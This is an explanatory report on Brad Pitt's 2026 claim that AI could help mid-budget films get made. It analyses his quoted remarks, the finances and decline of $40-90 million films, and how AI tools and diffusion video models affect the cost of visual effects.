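# Brad Pitt's claim that AI could help mid-budget films get made

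## What Brad Pitt said

On 10 August 2026, the magazine *Esquire* published a long interview with Brad Pitt, the American actor and film producer. Pitt said that artificial intelligence (AI), "if used as a tool", is going to help films with budgets of $40 million to $90 million get made. He also talked about AI copies of actors, the scans that productions have taken of his body over 20 years, and an AI song he had heard. News agencies and entertainment sites reported the budget remark within a day.

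Pitt had two films on the way. *Heart of the Beast*, a survival thriller directed by David Ayer, was due in cinemas on 25 September. Pitt plays a Special Forces officer stranded in the Alaskan wilderness with his combat dog, and he is also a producer, according to Bernabe (2026) in *Brad Pitt opens up about sobriety, suicidal thoughts and more*. In the other film, he returns as Cliff Booth, the stuntman from *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*. Reporters in August called it *The Adventures of Cliff Booth*, but it has since been renamed *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*. Its director, David Fincher, has disclosed that he used AI in it, as Strange (2026) reported in *Did David Fincher’s AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint*. According to GeekTyrant's *Brad Pitt Says AI Could Help Save Mid-Budget Movies*, Quentin Tarantino wrote the script but decided against directing it, so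 Pitt asked if he could take it to Fincher. Pitt handed Fincher the script on a plane, and Fincher agreed before they landed.

Pitt co-founded his production company, Plan B, in 2001. MovieWeb lists *The Departed* and *The Tree of Life* among its credits. Even The A.V. Club's scornful *Brad Pitt is embracing AI for the sake of mid-budget movies* grants that Plan B makes the kind of film he was talking about and that he knows how to get a $90 million one made. So he knows the subject, but he also has a stake in it as both a producer and an actor. A producer has to find the money for a film and gains when it costs less. An actor sells his own face, voice and judgement, and stands to lose if a studio can get something close enough from a computer. Pitt was warm about AI from a producer's point of view but wary of it from an actor's.

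### The terms

A film's *production budget* is the cost of making it, excluding marketing and distribution, which add a good deal more. In this report, a *mid-budget film* is one with a production budget of $40 million to $90 million, the range Pitt named.

*Visual effects* (VFX) are images that artists create or change by computer, during or after filming. They include obvious effects, such as a dragon or an exploding bridge, and less noticeable ones, such as removing a safety wire or adding storeys to a building that the crew only half built.

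*Generative AI* is software trained on many examples to produce new images, video, speech or music, usually from a written request or an existing picture. In conventional effects work, an artist models an object, gives it a surface, lights it and places it in the shot. A generative system can produce a finished-looking picture without these steps, and the artist then guides the result by changing the request and choosing among the versions.

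A *digital replica* is a computer-made version of a real, identifiable performer's face, body or voice. It may start from a *body scan*, a measured 3D record of the performer.

### The remarks and the questions behind them

According to Orfanidou (2026), in *Μπραντ Πιτ για AI*, an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost, Pitt made the claim when an interviewer asked him about AI, particularly its use for visual effects that can be very expensive by conventional methods. Pitt acknowledged "a lot of pushback against AI" and then called it "the very thing" that would help mid-budget films get made, provided it serves as a tool.

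In that sentence, as reporters quoted it, Pitt mentions neither effects nor savings. Both come from the question and from the journalists' summaries. Deccan Chronicle's *Brad Pitt Says AI Could Help Get More Mid-Budget Films Made* and Rediff's *Brad Pitt Discusses AI's Potential To Revive Mid-Budget Films And Actor Concerns* (2026) both describe AI as "making expensive visual effects more accessible". They are printings of the same agency report, which the first outlet credits to AP and the second to PTI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The summary is still fair, because Pitt was asked about the price of effects and answered with a range of budgets, which most naturally refers to money. But the cost argument is partly a reconstruction, and Pitt may have had other savings in mind as well.

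Reports differ on which question prompted Pitt's remark about copying actors. Cooper-Fiske of the Press Association writes in *Brad Pitt says AI will allow mid-budget films to get made* that Pitt was first told about an AI video of himself fighting Tom Cruise, which had spread on social media, and then asked whether the technology could eventually replace actors. The film-maker Ruairi Robinson had made the video in February from a two-line prompt, according to The National (2026). Deccan Chronicle reports that the question was whether AI could replicate one of Pitt's performances. Reality Tea's *Brad Pitt Defends AI as Debate Over Its Role in Movies Intensifies* (2026) gives a narrower question, whether the production could have used an AI version of Pitt for *Heart of the Beast*.

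Reality Tea, a celebrity site that would normally be the weakest of the three sources, includes a false start that the other two cut. Pitt began "Well, they would have got it—no, because—well" before saying "it depends on who's creating it". "They would have got it" makes much more sense as an answer about one film than about the future of a profession. The interviewer may also have asked several of these questions in a row.

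The difference affects what Pitt conceded at the end of his answer. He said it depends on who is telling the story and who is asking for a given emotion, and on that person being able to "mine through whatever AI provides" and push it further in one direction. He then said, "So they could, but the final product might not be my choices". If the question was about a single film, "so they could" meant that someone could put together a passable Brad Pitt performance for it. Under Cooper-Fiske's wording, it meant that AI could replace actors in general, a much bigger concession. The narrower reading has better support, since everything else in the answer concerns his own choices and what he "found and discovered" in the part.

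Reports also differ on where they place his best-known phrase from the interview, that this will be "a very interesting experiment". Ortiz (2026), in *Brad Pitt Sees AI as a 'Tool'*, puts it just before the budget remark, where it seems to be about AI in film generally, and GeekTyrant joins the two in a headline. Of the longer extracts, Cooper-Fiske's has it at the end of the answer about copying actors, and in Reality Tea's, Pitt goes directly from the experiment to the AI song. He was probably calling the imitation of performers an experiment, so the phrase is poor evidence that he was hedging about budgets.

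Neither Cooper-Fiske nor Deccan Chronicle reports what question prompted the remark on scans. Pitt said that people in the business are "telling us all to … scan ourselves". He said that productions have scanned him for 20 years, and that his contracts have always made him the owner of the scans, which he then has destroyed. He now half regrets destroying them, saying "I should have kept them!"

Pitt seems to have brought up the song unprompted too, as a comparison. He said it was "pretty damn good" but had "a repetitive nature to it", and that it would not be the same as hearing a woman's or a person's own voice. He was more critical of the idea that AI could match a live show. The A.V. Club reports that he thinks AI could never recreate a Paris concert at which Thom Yorke joined Flea's jazz band for some Marvin Gaye covers. Reality Tea quotes him as saying "AI cannot do that", but presents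 it as a comment on whether AI can depict emotion. Both outlets may well be reporting the same remark.

### What he asserted, allowed and left out

Pitt predicted that AI "is going to" help mid-budget films get made. Deccan Chronicle and GeekTyrant softened this to "could help" in their headlines, while Cooper-Fiske's headline says AI "will allow" the films to get made, which suggests that nothing else stands in the way. GeekTyrant also describes AI as helping to "save" mid-budget movies, a stronger claim than Pitt's. He would be right if AI were the deciding factor in getting a handful of these films made each year, even if mid-budget films kept declining overall.

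Pitt said AI could help "if used as a tool", but he did not explain that condition. Ortiz takes it to mean using AI smartly, Reality Tea takes it to mean using AI creatively, and GeekTyrant takes it to mean cutting the cost of effects without replacing the artists and performers who make the film. Only GeekTyrant's reading rules much out, and it is hard to reconcile with the saving. Much of what a production pays for in effects is people's time, so a tool that makes effects much cheaper will usually do so by reducing the hours people work. Pitt's answer about copying suggests he may have meant that a person with a story to tell should still make the choices. A film could meet that condition and still employ half as many effects artists. The condition is also so loose that anyone could defend the prediction after a disappointing film by saying its makers did not use AI as a tool.

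Pitt allowed that AI might be used to copy actors, but he did not predict that studios will do it or say that they should. He objected that the result might lack *his* decisions, the ones an actor reaches by working through a scene. This objection is about where a performance comes from, and it could be true even if no one in the audience could tell the copy from Pitt.

In the remarks that reporters quoted, Pitt gave no figure for the saving and named no method, type of effect, or film that AI had already made affordable. The A.V. Club complained about this lack of detail and added that AI's supposed savings have yet to appear in practice. Thomas Righini Carrington, co-founder of James Drake Media, replied in the trade magazine *Broadcast* that Pitt is right about the economics, and said he had watched it happen. He runs an awards event for AI films, which gives him first-hand knowledge and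 also a reason to be enthusiastic.

### The claim as a chain

Taken with the question that prompted it, Pitt's main claim is that AI makes visual effects cheaper, which lowers the production budget, and that the lower budget gets the film approved, or "greenlit", by a studio or other backer who would otherwise have turned it down. Righini Carrington reads the remark in much the same way, as being about a "cost lever" on effects-heavy films that studios have largely stopped approving.

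It is unclear which films Pitt had in mind. He may have meant films that already cost $40 million to $90 million and would become a little cheaper, or more ambitious films that would conventionally cost $120 million and that AI would bring into that range. The more ambitious films would need a much larger saving, but they are also likely to have more effects to save on.

Each link can fail separately. The first fails if artists spend as long fixing the AI images as they would have spent making the shot, or if the tools suit only shots that were already cheap to make.

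The second link depends on how much of the budget goes on effects, because the percentage saved is the effects share multiplied by the percentage cut in the cost of effects. If a hypothetical $60 million film spends $12 million, or 20% of its budget, on effects and AI halves that bill, the film saves $6 million, or 10% of its budget. A drama that spends 3% on effects would save 1.5% from the same cut. The budget falls only if the production doesn't spend the savings. If effects cost half as much, a director may ask for twice as many, making the film look better without reducing its budget.

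The third link is about why the backer refused. If a studio liked the hypothetical film but could not quite justify spending $60 million, $54 million might be low enough. If it doubted that people would go to a cinema to see the film, saving $6 million would reduce the possible loss but would not attract more viewers.

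## How a mid-budget film is paid for, and why studios make fewer

Before approving a film, a studio compares its expected cost with what it is forecast to earn over several years. Most of the cost is production and marketing. The income arrives in stages, which the industry calls *windows*. The film plays in cinemas first, then is sold and rented for home viewing, then goes to subscription services and television. Airlines, music and merchandise add smaller amounts. At each stage, some of the money comes from abroad, through the studio's own offices or from local distributors who buy the rights.

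Cinema tickets often bring in less than half of a film's revenue. In 2016 the film-data researcher Stephen Follows analysed private accounts for 82 Hollywood films costing $30 million to $100 million, a slightly wider range than Pitt's. Cinemas supplied 30% of the revenue for thrillers and 38% for horror films. But the cinema run also affects later income. According to Long Angle's *How Movies Make Money*, it "set the price for everything downstream", since a television channel will pay more for a film that people have heard of.

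The 82 films cost an average of $174.3 million to make and release and brought in an average of $179.5 million, a profit of 3%. The studios probably did better than that. The screenwriter John August (2011), in *How movie money works*, explained that a studio charges each film a distribution fee, so it can make money from a film that shows a loss on paper.

An independent producer has to raise the money from several sources. Foreign distributors may buy the rights before filming starts, and many governments offer tax credits to productions that spend money locally. One producer's sample plan, in a company filing on CapEdge, assumes that a film will still need $6 million in cash after those sales and credits.

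### How a streaming service's sum differs

A film that goes straight to a streaming service sells no tickets, so it has no break-even gross. Instead, the service has to estimate how many people will join, or put off cancelling, because of the film. For example, a $60 million film would cover its production budget if it kept 500,000 people subscribing for an extra year at $10 a month. Outsiders can rarely check these estimates because the services keep most of their viewing data private.

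Streaming services also buy films outright. Follows points out in *Why the film business is considerably riskier than it used to be* that a producer who sells worldwide rights for a fixed price is sure of the income but gives up the chance to profit from a surprise hit. Under the older system, a film that did badly in cinemas had several more chances to earn its money back, and a popular one kept earning for years.

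Amazon does some of both. Its Christmas action film *Red One* underperformed in cinemas, then drew 50 million viewers in its first weekend on Prime Video. CUNY (2025) quotes Jennifer Salke, the former head of Amazon MGM Studios, who credited the cinema release and its advertising with making those viewers aware of the film. A company that thinks this way can accept a loss in cinemas and count part of it as the cost of promoting its service. Amazon's eight cinema releases of 2025 sold an average of $27.6 million in tickets worldwide and cost an average of $21.2 million to make, according to S&P Global's *Major studios shave film slate costs by 2.8%* (2026). S&P Global expects the eight films to lose a total of $5.3 million.

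### Where the production budget goes

In his guide to blockbuster finances, Follows divides a film's production budget into development, pre-production, shooting and post-production, which includes visual effects, editing, sound and music. The budget covers most wages, but not the share of the film's later income that leading actors and directors may also receive.

Talent fees can take up a large part of a mid-budget film's budget. An A-list actor can still command $20 million, according to The Ankler's *Hollywood's Two-Tier Economy*. That is 22% of a $90 million budget and half of a $40 million one. Spending on effects ranges from almost nothing in a family drama to a large part of the budget in science fiction. Typical ranges for each department are hard to establish because studios seldom release even the total. Follows (2025) found in *No-one knows how much movies cost to make anymore*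 that fewer than 4% of films have any public budget figure, and that many of those figures are unreliable.

If the hypothetical $60 million film with the $12 million effects bill also pays one star $20 million, it has $28 million left for everything else, including the director, writers, other actors, crew, sets, editing and music. Persuading the star to take $14 million up front would save $6 million, as much as halving the effects bill. The dealmakers who spoke to The Ankler favour a similar approach, with pay that depends on how well the film does.

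### The break-even formula

The *break-even gross* is the amount a film must take in cinema ticket sales to recover its production and marketing costs, after counting its other income:

**G = (B + M − A) / s**

G is the break-even gross, B the production budget, M the marketing cost, A the net income from everything except cinema tickets, and s the share of ticket sales that returns to the studio. The studio receives s × G from cinemas, so the film breaks even when s × G + A equals B + M.

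Suppose a film has B = 60, M = 40 and A = 30, all in millions of dollars, and s = 0.5. Then G = (60 + 40 − 30) / 0.5 = 140. The film has to sell $140 million of tickets, or 2.3 times its production budget.

The value of s is a rough average. ArtsJournal quotes an account from the mid-2000s in which cinemas keep half of ticket sales. By that account, a typical studio film that costs $63.6 million to make and $34.4 million to market needs nearly $200 million in ticket sales to break even in cinemas alone. According to a Macmillan textbook, studios get closer to 40%. Contracts differ, and the share used to change during a film's run. The film columnist David Poland describes deals from before fixed rates became common in the 1990s, in which the distributor's share fell from 90% to 20% over a long run.

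The table shows what happens to the illustrative film when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Break-even gross ($ million) |
|---|---|
| No change | 140 |
| Production budget falls from 60 to 54 | 128 |
| Marketing rises from 40 to 60 | 180 |
| Other income falls from 30 to 10 | 180 |
| Studio's share of tickets falls from 50% to 40% | 175 |

Every $1 million saved in production lowers the break-even gross by $2 million, because the studio receives only half of ticket sales. This helps Pitt's case, but the other changes in the table are also realistic, and they are larger. Follows found that marketing cost 100% to 120% of the production budget for the 82 films in his study, which would mean $60 million to $72 million here. Those films came out when home viewing brought in more, so their other income was probably also well above $30 million.

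The formula also explains a common rule of thumb, that a film probably makes a profit if it grosses twice its budget. When s is one half, a film that grosses twice its budget gets its budget back from cinemas, so it breaks even only if its other income covers its marketing costs. Follows tested the rule on 29 films that cost over $100 million, and it was right for 24. The other five lost money although they grossed at least twice their budgets.

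A studio also has to consider how much it could lose. If the illustrative film sells only $60 million of tickets, the studio receives $30 million from cinemas and $30 million from elsewhere, and loses $40 million, or $34 million with the $6 million saving. The saving turns a loss into a profit only if ticket sales are between $128 million and $140 million, and nobody can forecast a film's gross that precisely.

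### How many mid-budget films studios release

Published counts of mid-budget films use different budget bands from Pitt's, and they rely a good deal on estimates because so few budgets are public. Reported budgets also tend to be too low. For films in the $30 million to $100 million range, Follows found that the true budget was on average 6.2% higher than the figure on Wikipedia.

The rating agency Standard & Poor's studied 3,406 films that seven large studios released between 2000 and October 2017. CFO reported that 2,056 of those released in 2000–2010 cost less than $100 million, compared with 1,008 of those released in 2011–2017. The first period covers eleven years and the second seven, so the yearly average fell from about 187 to about 144, or 23%. These figures include very cheap films, so the fall in Pitt's range could have been larger or smaller.

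The largest studios have cut back further since then. The Numbers' *Domestic Movie Theatrical Market Summary 1995 to 2025* shows that wide releases, films shown in many cinemas at once, fell from 80 in 2019 to 49 in 2024 at the six major studios it lists. Other distributors' wide releases rose from 43 to 84, so the total increased from 123 to 133. A producer turned down by a major studio may still find a distributor, though perhaps not one able to spend $60 million. By S&P Global's count, which covers more companies, the major studios released 78 new films and 19 re-releases in 2025, compared with an average of 112 films a year for 2011–2019.

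Mid-budget films look much more common if the term covers a wide range of budgets. *Hollywood Diversity Report 2025* (Ramón, Tran and colleagues, 2025) covers the top English-language cinema releases of 2024. Its percentages work out at 18 films costing under $10 million, 58 costing between $10 million and $100 million, and 27 costing $100 million or more. Yet The Ankler says that films costing $50 million to $100 million have "all but gone extinct", as studios choose between franchise films and films they can make for $30 million or less. Both can be roughly right if most of the 58 films were near the bottom of their range. The report's sample also leaves out films that sold few tickets.

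The tracking company ProdPro counted 829 films entering production in 2025, up 19% on the year before, and found that almost all the growth was in lower-budget projects. The number of films under $40 million rose by 24%, so the number with larger budgets must have grown more slowly, if it grew at all. Sohonet (2026), a technology supplier to the film and television industry, reported early in the year that medium-budget titles were becoming more prominent among the productions it tracks, but it warned that the sample was small.

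By late spring, 2026 had brought at least 13% more cinema releases than any other year since the pandemic, according to Stat Significant's *6 Reasons to Be (Cautiously) Optimistic About Movies in 2026* (2026). But barely 300 films were due to play in cinemas that summer, compared with about 400 in the summer of 2019, before the pandemic, according to OPB's *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing* (2026).

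### Why the number fell

The actor Matt Damon has blamed the loss of DVD income. *Has the mid-budget drama disappeared?*, by Follows, quotes an interview in which Damon said that when the DVD market dried up, margins shrank and studios preferred to "bet big on these big titles". DVDs were a $16 billion market in 2008, according to Stat Significant, and nothing has replaced them on the same terms. A disc sold for about $30 and cost a fraction of that to make. Under a typical streaming licence, the service pays one fee and the film-makers get nothing extra if the film becomes popular, according to the University of Virginia's *Why Are Movie Reboots So Successful?*.

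This is a fall in A in the formula, and the timing fits the decline that Standard & Poor's measured. But it doesn't fully explain why mid-budget films suffered most. Among the 82 films in the 2016 study, science fiction, animation and action earned the most from home viewing relative to their budgets, while romances and thrillers earned the most from television. Losing DVDs should therefore have hurt films in the first group at least as much as romances, but big films had revenue from foreign cinemas to make up for it.

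Foreign sales are a large part of why studios make fewer mid-budget films. The major studios took 51.8% of their box office from abroad in 2000–2010 and 60.3% from 2011 onwards, according to CFO. Dialogue and local references appeal less to foreign audiences than action does. In Den of Geek's *The Quiet Return of the Mid-Budget Movie*, the producer Jerry Bruckheimer recalls trying to get a sports film made for $30 million to $40 million. Disney told him it might do well in America but would not get "foreign traction", a problem that a cheaper production would not have solved.

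Marketing puts mid-budget films at a further disadvantage. It cost 100% to 120% of the production budget for films in Pitt's approximate range, but only 81% for the blockbusters that Follows studied. Follows argues that once a studio is advertising a film everywhere, it can't usefully double the advertising for a film that cost twice as much. Similarly, a studio that saves $6 million on effects still has just as many people to tell about the film, so its marketing cost stays the same.

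Franchises compete with mid-budget films for a studio's money. Standard & Poor's found that films costing $200 million or more grossed 3.69 times their budgets worldwide, and more predictably than cheaper films. Films costing $20 million to $99 million grossed 2.52 times their budgets, the lowest multiple of any group. These multiples exclude marketing costs and all later income, so they don't measure profit. But given these figures, a studio could reasonably decide to make fewer films and spend more on each. In 2025 franchises made up more than half of the major studios' wide releases for the first time since 2021, according to Luminate's *How Film Franchise Power Shifted in 2025*.

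It is less clear whether franchises also drove audiences away from other films. In *What A Century (Plus a Pandemic) Does to Moviegoing*, the analyst Matthew Ball argues that franchises did not damage cinema-going. The average American bought 4.31 tickets in 2009 and 3.46 in 2019. Between 2002 and 2019, the whole fall in tickets per person came from films outside each year's top 25. Ball notes that cinemas would have shown more of these films if people had wanted to see them. This is good evidence that demand for smaller films fell, but it doesn't show why. People would also buy fewer tickets for mid-budget films if studios stopped making and advertising good ones.

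Streaming has replaced some mid-budget films and given people less reason to go to the cinema. About 30% of new streaming series are dramas, according to Stat Significant's *Why Did Hollywood Stop Making Dramas?*, and many of these stories could have been films. Mid-budget films may also skip cinemas, so a count of cinema releases exaggerates the decline in production. The number of US films entering production with budgets above $15 million rose between 2017 and 2021, reaching 226, according to Statista's *Number of feature movies entering production in the United States* (2022). Films now reach homes about 37 days after opening in US cinemas, on average, by Follows's estimate. That is half the wait before the pandemic, and a mildly curious viewer can easily wait that long.

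The change in habits has lasted even through a good year. Fortune (2026) reported that US and Canadian cinemas took a record $4.765 billion in the summer of 2026, but had sold nearly 249 million fewer tickets by mid-August than in the same period of 2019. Higher prices made up the difference. Follows argues that cinemagoing has gone from a habit to a treat, and that mid-budget films depend on the habit. People who go every week will try a legal thriller because it happens to be on, while people who go three times a year will probably choose something they already know they want to see. Late in 2025, CUNY counted 25 dramas and comedies released over three months and found no hits among them.

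### The films that did well, and what cost has to do with it

Some recent results are more encouraging. *The Drama* made $100 million in 2026 from what The A.V. Club calls a modest budget. Monocle credits *Sinners*, *Bridget Jones: Mad About the Boy*, *The Monkey* and *28 Years Later* with ample returns in 2025, and says that studios now see mid-budget films as the lower risk. *The Monkey*, though, is a low-budget horror film, and two of the others are sequels. By Stat Significant's count, eight of the twelve highest-grossing films of 2026 in the US and Canada, as of May, did not belong to an existing franchise.

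Films overall have also done better. Sohonet, which treats a gross of 2.5 times the budget as breaking even, compared films released before and after the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The share that reached that level rose from 26% to 37%, though nearly two-thirds still fell short.

*The Drama* is limited evidence for films in Pitt's budget range. With the illustrative marketing cost, other income and ticket share, a film that grosses $100 million breaks even on a production budget of $40 million, the bottom of his range. A $60 million film with the same ticket sales would lose $20 million. Hits like *The Drama* encourage studios to make films for $30 million, which they are already doing.

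Paul Thomas Anderson's *One Battle After Another* is a better example of cost as the obstacle. It cost around $150 million and grossed more than $200 million. An agent told The Ankler that it would have been "a huge success" at $60 million or $80 million and would have looked no different. The formula supports the claim about success. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, the break-even gross is $320 million on a budget of $150 million, $180 million on $80 million and $140 million on $60 million. However, the agent was judging the budget with knowledge of the gross, which Warner Bros. did not have when it approved the film.

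For dramas, weak or uncertain income is a larger problem than production cost. They are among the cheapest films to make, yet Stat Significant finds that they have declined more sharply than comedies and gross less than any other major type of film. This suggests that production cost is not the main obstacle in general. Damon could not raise $23 million, little more than half of Pitt's minimum, for *Behind the Candelabra* in 2012, even with himself and Michael Douglas starring and Steven Soderbergh directing. Films like these also have few effects for AI to make cheaper.

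Production cost matters more for an ambitious film that is likely to find an audience but not a big enough one. Of the blockbusters that Follows studied, only a third of those costing $100 million to $125 million made money, compared with three-quarters of those costing $200 million or more. The sample is small, but it suggests that films costing a little over $100 million need blockbuster marketing but don't reliably draw a blockbuster audience. On the illustrative figures, cutting a film's production cost from $120 million to $90 million would lower its break-even gross from $260 million to $200 million. That might well change a studio's decision, but the production would have to save $30 million.

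## How AI lowers the cost of visual effects

How much AI saves on visual effects depends on what effects artists do all day and how much of it software can take over.

A five-second shot in an imaginary thriller shows two actors walking along a quay at night while a ship burns in the harbour behind them. The crew filmed the actors in a car park with a moving camera, and a microphone is visible at the top of the picture. At the usual 24 frames a second, the shot has 120 frames.

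### One shot by the conventional method

Artists start by tracking the camera, or *matchmoving*. Software picks out fixed details, such as cracks in the tarmac, and uses their movement across the frame to work out how the real camera moved. A virtual camera then follows the same path through the digital harbour. If the path is slightly wrong, the ship will seem to slide.

Next, someone has to cut the actors out of the car park. If the crew used a green screen, software can remove everything green, although hair and blurred hands usually need extra work. Without a green screen, an artist draws outlines around each actor and adjusts them through the shot, often frame by frame. This is called *rotoscoping*, or roto, and it produces a *matte*, a mask marking which parts of each frame to keep. Another artist paints out the microphone and fills the gap with what should have been behind it.

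The harbour may be a set of 3D models or a detailed picture known as a matte painting. Artists give the models surfaces and place virtual lights to match the light on the actors. The computer then *renders* the harbour, which means calculating how it looks in each frame.

The fire and water need a simulation. The software divides the space into small cells and calculates how gas, heat or liquid moves between them from one moment to the next. Netflix says its effects company Scanline won a technical Academy Award for Flowline, a program of this kind. The method produces convincing movement, but an artist who wants a taller flame has to change the fuel or the wind and run the simulation again.

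A compositor then combines all the layers, matching their colour, focus and grain, and adds firelight to the actors' faces. The effects supervisor and the director review the result and ask for changes. *The Core Skills of VFX Handbook 2025* (Walker, 2025) warns students entering the British industry that a perfect first version is very rare. A late request for a bigger fire may send the shot back several steps.

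Few published figures exist for the hours each step takes, and the hours vary from shot to shot. But roto and removal work grow with the number of frames, and a two-hour film has about 173,000, as the media analyst Doug Shapiro points out in *AI Use Cases in Hollywood*. In the trade magazine VFX Voice, Lala Gavgavian, president of the effects company Digital Domain, names roto, green-screen removal and the cleaning of motion-capture data as labour-intensive tasks that AI is automating. For the quay shot, cutting out the actors would take long hours of routine work, while the burning ship would probably need fewer but more specialised people.

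### Tools that automate one task

Roland Berger's *AI in VFX* (2026) used an AI agent to compare 313 software features, mostly taken from software makers' documents, with a list of 82 steps in effects work. It found the most AI activity in well-defined tasks whose results are easy to check, including rotoscoping, clean-up, making mattes and generating surface textures. The study shows what software companies offer, but it does not measure how many hours the features save.

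One of those features is CopyCat, part of the compositing program Nuke. An artist finishes a few frames by hand, a neural network trains on them, and the software applies the same change to the rest. On the quay shot, the artist might outline the actors in 10 frames and then correct 20 of the other 110, working on 30 frames instead of 120. The real saving in work would be smaller, because ordinary roto software already fills in some of the frames between hand-drawn outlines.

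Studios already use generative tools in Adobe's editing and effects programs for jobs like removing the microphone. McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* lists removing booms and extending shots among the small jobs that "once absorbed hundreds of staff hours". AI can also help to place the harbour at the right distance behind the actors. According to TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production*, researchers at Eyeline, the Netflix company that has absorbed Scanline, built FlashDepth, a tool that estimates from ordinary video how far away each part of the picture is.

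*Dream machine* (2026) reports that AI has cut the set-up time for a matte painting by 70%, from 4 hours to 1.2 hours a shot. The figure covers only set-up, and the paper's table doesn't include the measurement method. In rendering, denoising software lets the computer calculate fewer rays of light by removing the speckle that results.

AI has made less progress with the burning ship. Roland Berger found machine-learning tools for simulating cloth, hair and muscle that copy the results of slower calculations. But Mohsen Mousavi, a vice-president at Eyeline, told a conference in Turin in October 2026 that generative models still give unpredictable results with water, according to Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*. He added that effects artists often need liquids to break the laws of physics to get the look they want. Eyeline is trying to let artists adjust a liquid's thickness, speed and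 foam directly.

AI changes the review of effects shots least. Roland Berger found little AI aimed at supervision, art direction or keeping one shot consistent with the next. Faster tools may even lead to more reviews, because a director who can see a new version the same afternoon may ask for more versions.

### Tools that alter footage already shot

InterPositive, which the actor and director Ben Affleck founded in 2022, makes tools for changing a film's existing footage. Netflix bought the company in March 2026, for $587 million according to Фильм Про's *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*. The tools adjust colour, reframe shots and apply effects during post-production, and are not meant for making a film from scratch, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026). They can also correct lighting, replace backgrounds and supply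 missing shots.

Suppose the editor of the thriller needs a closer view of one actor on the quay that nobody filmed. Normally the production would have to bring back the actor and crew or do without the shot. A tool that can build the closer view from existing footage could save a day's filming.

Accounts differ on how InterPositive trains its model. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck says the team filmed its own footage on a soundstage and used it to train fairly small models of film-making technique. TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup* says the model trains solely on a production's dailies, the footage its crew shoots each day. The company probably trained a general model on the soundstage footage and then adapts it to each film. Netflix's technology chief, Elizabeth Stone, told TheWrap that the tool is "tailored to that specific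 production", which would fit this explanation. Footage from the same film gives a model examples of the right faces, lenses and light, which should help it to match them. In March, Stone said the tool was not yet ready for every production.

Eyeline works in a similar way. According to Фильм Про, it films actors on sparse sets under flat light instead of generating shots from a text prompt alone. It then uses AI to change the location, crowd, lighting and even the camera position while keeping the performance.

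### How a model generates a shot

A video generator can also produce the quay, ship and fire together, without modelling or simulating any of them. Most such generators are *diffusion models*. To train one, engineers take real pictures and spoil them with random noise, using this formula:

**x_t = √(a_t) · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e**

The original picture, x_0, is a list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of every point. The step number t runs from 0, for a clean picture, to a final step T, when almost nothing but noise is left. The picture at step t is x_t. The noise, e, is a list of the same length as x_0, with each number drawn at random from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The number a_t sets the mixture of picture and noise. Engineers choose its values in advance so that it falls from almost 1 at the first steps to almost 0 at the last. The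 square roots keep the overall spread of the numbers roughly constant.

For example, suppose a point has a brightness of 0.8, a_t is 0.64 and the noise at that point is −0.5. The new value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or 0.34.

A neural network receives x_t, t and usually a caption describing the picture, and predicts the noise, e. The training software added that noise, so it can measure the error in the prediction and adjust the network to reduce it. After a very large number of examples, the network can separate noise from faces, water and brick walls quite accurately. Many newer models predict a closely related quantity but work on the same principle.

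The software can also use the predicted noise to estimate the clean picture. It multiplies the predicted noise by √(1 − a_t), subtracts the result from x_t, and divides by √(a_t). In the example, a slightly wrong prediction of −0.4 gives (0.34 + 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.725, close to the true value of 0.8.

Generation runs the process backwards. The software starts at step T with pure noise, and the network predicts how much of each number is noise. The software uses this prediction to estimate the clean picture, then mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before. It repeats these steps until no noise is left, usually skipping some values of T to finish in a few dozen rounds. It needs more than one round because thousands of different pictures could match the same heavily noised image, and the first estimate is a blurred average of them.

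To make the picture match a text prompt, the network predicts the noise twice in each round, once with the prompt and once without. The software then exaggerates the difference:

**guided prediction = e_n + w · (e_p − e_n)**

Here e_p is the prediction with the prompt, e_n is the prediction without it, and w is the strength of the guidance. When w is above 1, the picture matches the prompt more closely, though very high values make it look harsh and reduce variety across pictures.

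A frame from the film can also guide the process. The network receives the frame alongside the noise and uses it as, for example, the first frame of the new clip. To change only part of a shot, such as replacing a car park with a harbour while keeping the actors, the software keeps the filmed picture outside a matte and generates new imagery inside it.

### How video models keep frames consistent

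If a model generated 120 frames separately, the ship's funnel would look different in each one. A video model avoids this by treating the whole clip as x_0 and removing noise from all the frames together. Most models first compress the clip into a smaller set of numbers to reduce computation.

The network also uses *attention*, a mechanism that lets it use patches from other frames when it calculates a patch in one frame. If an actor's coat is red in frame 10, that affects the coat's color in frame 90, even if a lamp post hides the coat in between. The model also learns typical movement, such as the way smoke rises, from training on real video.

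In its simplest form, attention compares every patch with every other, so a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Doubling both the width and the height of the picture multiplies the number of comparisons by 16. Engineers have found shortcuts, but long clips at high resolution still take a lot of computation. A common solution is to generate a long shot in pieces, starting each from the last frames of the one before, but this allows small errors to build up.

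### Where the tools fall short

Mousavi estimates that generative models can do 60% to 70% of the work on a shot. Фильм Про reports that effects artists do the rest, which includes steadying faces, raising the resolution and giving the director full control. He did not say that the artists' part takes 30% to 40% of the usual time, and it could take much more because the easy part is already done.

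Attention works only within a clip. When the film cuts to a new angle, the model generates a new clip from new noise, so the ship's funnel may change unless an artist supplies pictures of the first version. Roland Berger says that productions need characters that look the same across shots and "art direction rather than repeated re-rolling". It points to programs such as ComfyUI, which link several models and editing tools into a repeatable sequence. Faults can also appear within a shot. *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after early screenings of *Cliff Booth*, the film-maker and critic Patrick Tomasso complained of faces that change mid-scene, "goofy physics" and garbled fine lines. These faults are typical of generated video, but a viewer cannot be sure which tool caused them.

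AI-generated effects are hard to control because a prompt describes a result only loosely. A supervisor may want the same flame, but 10% taller and two frames later. An artist can make that change in a simulation by adjusting a few settings, but an AI generator may produce a different flame.

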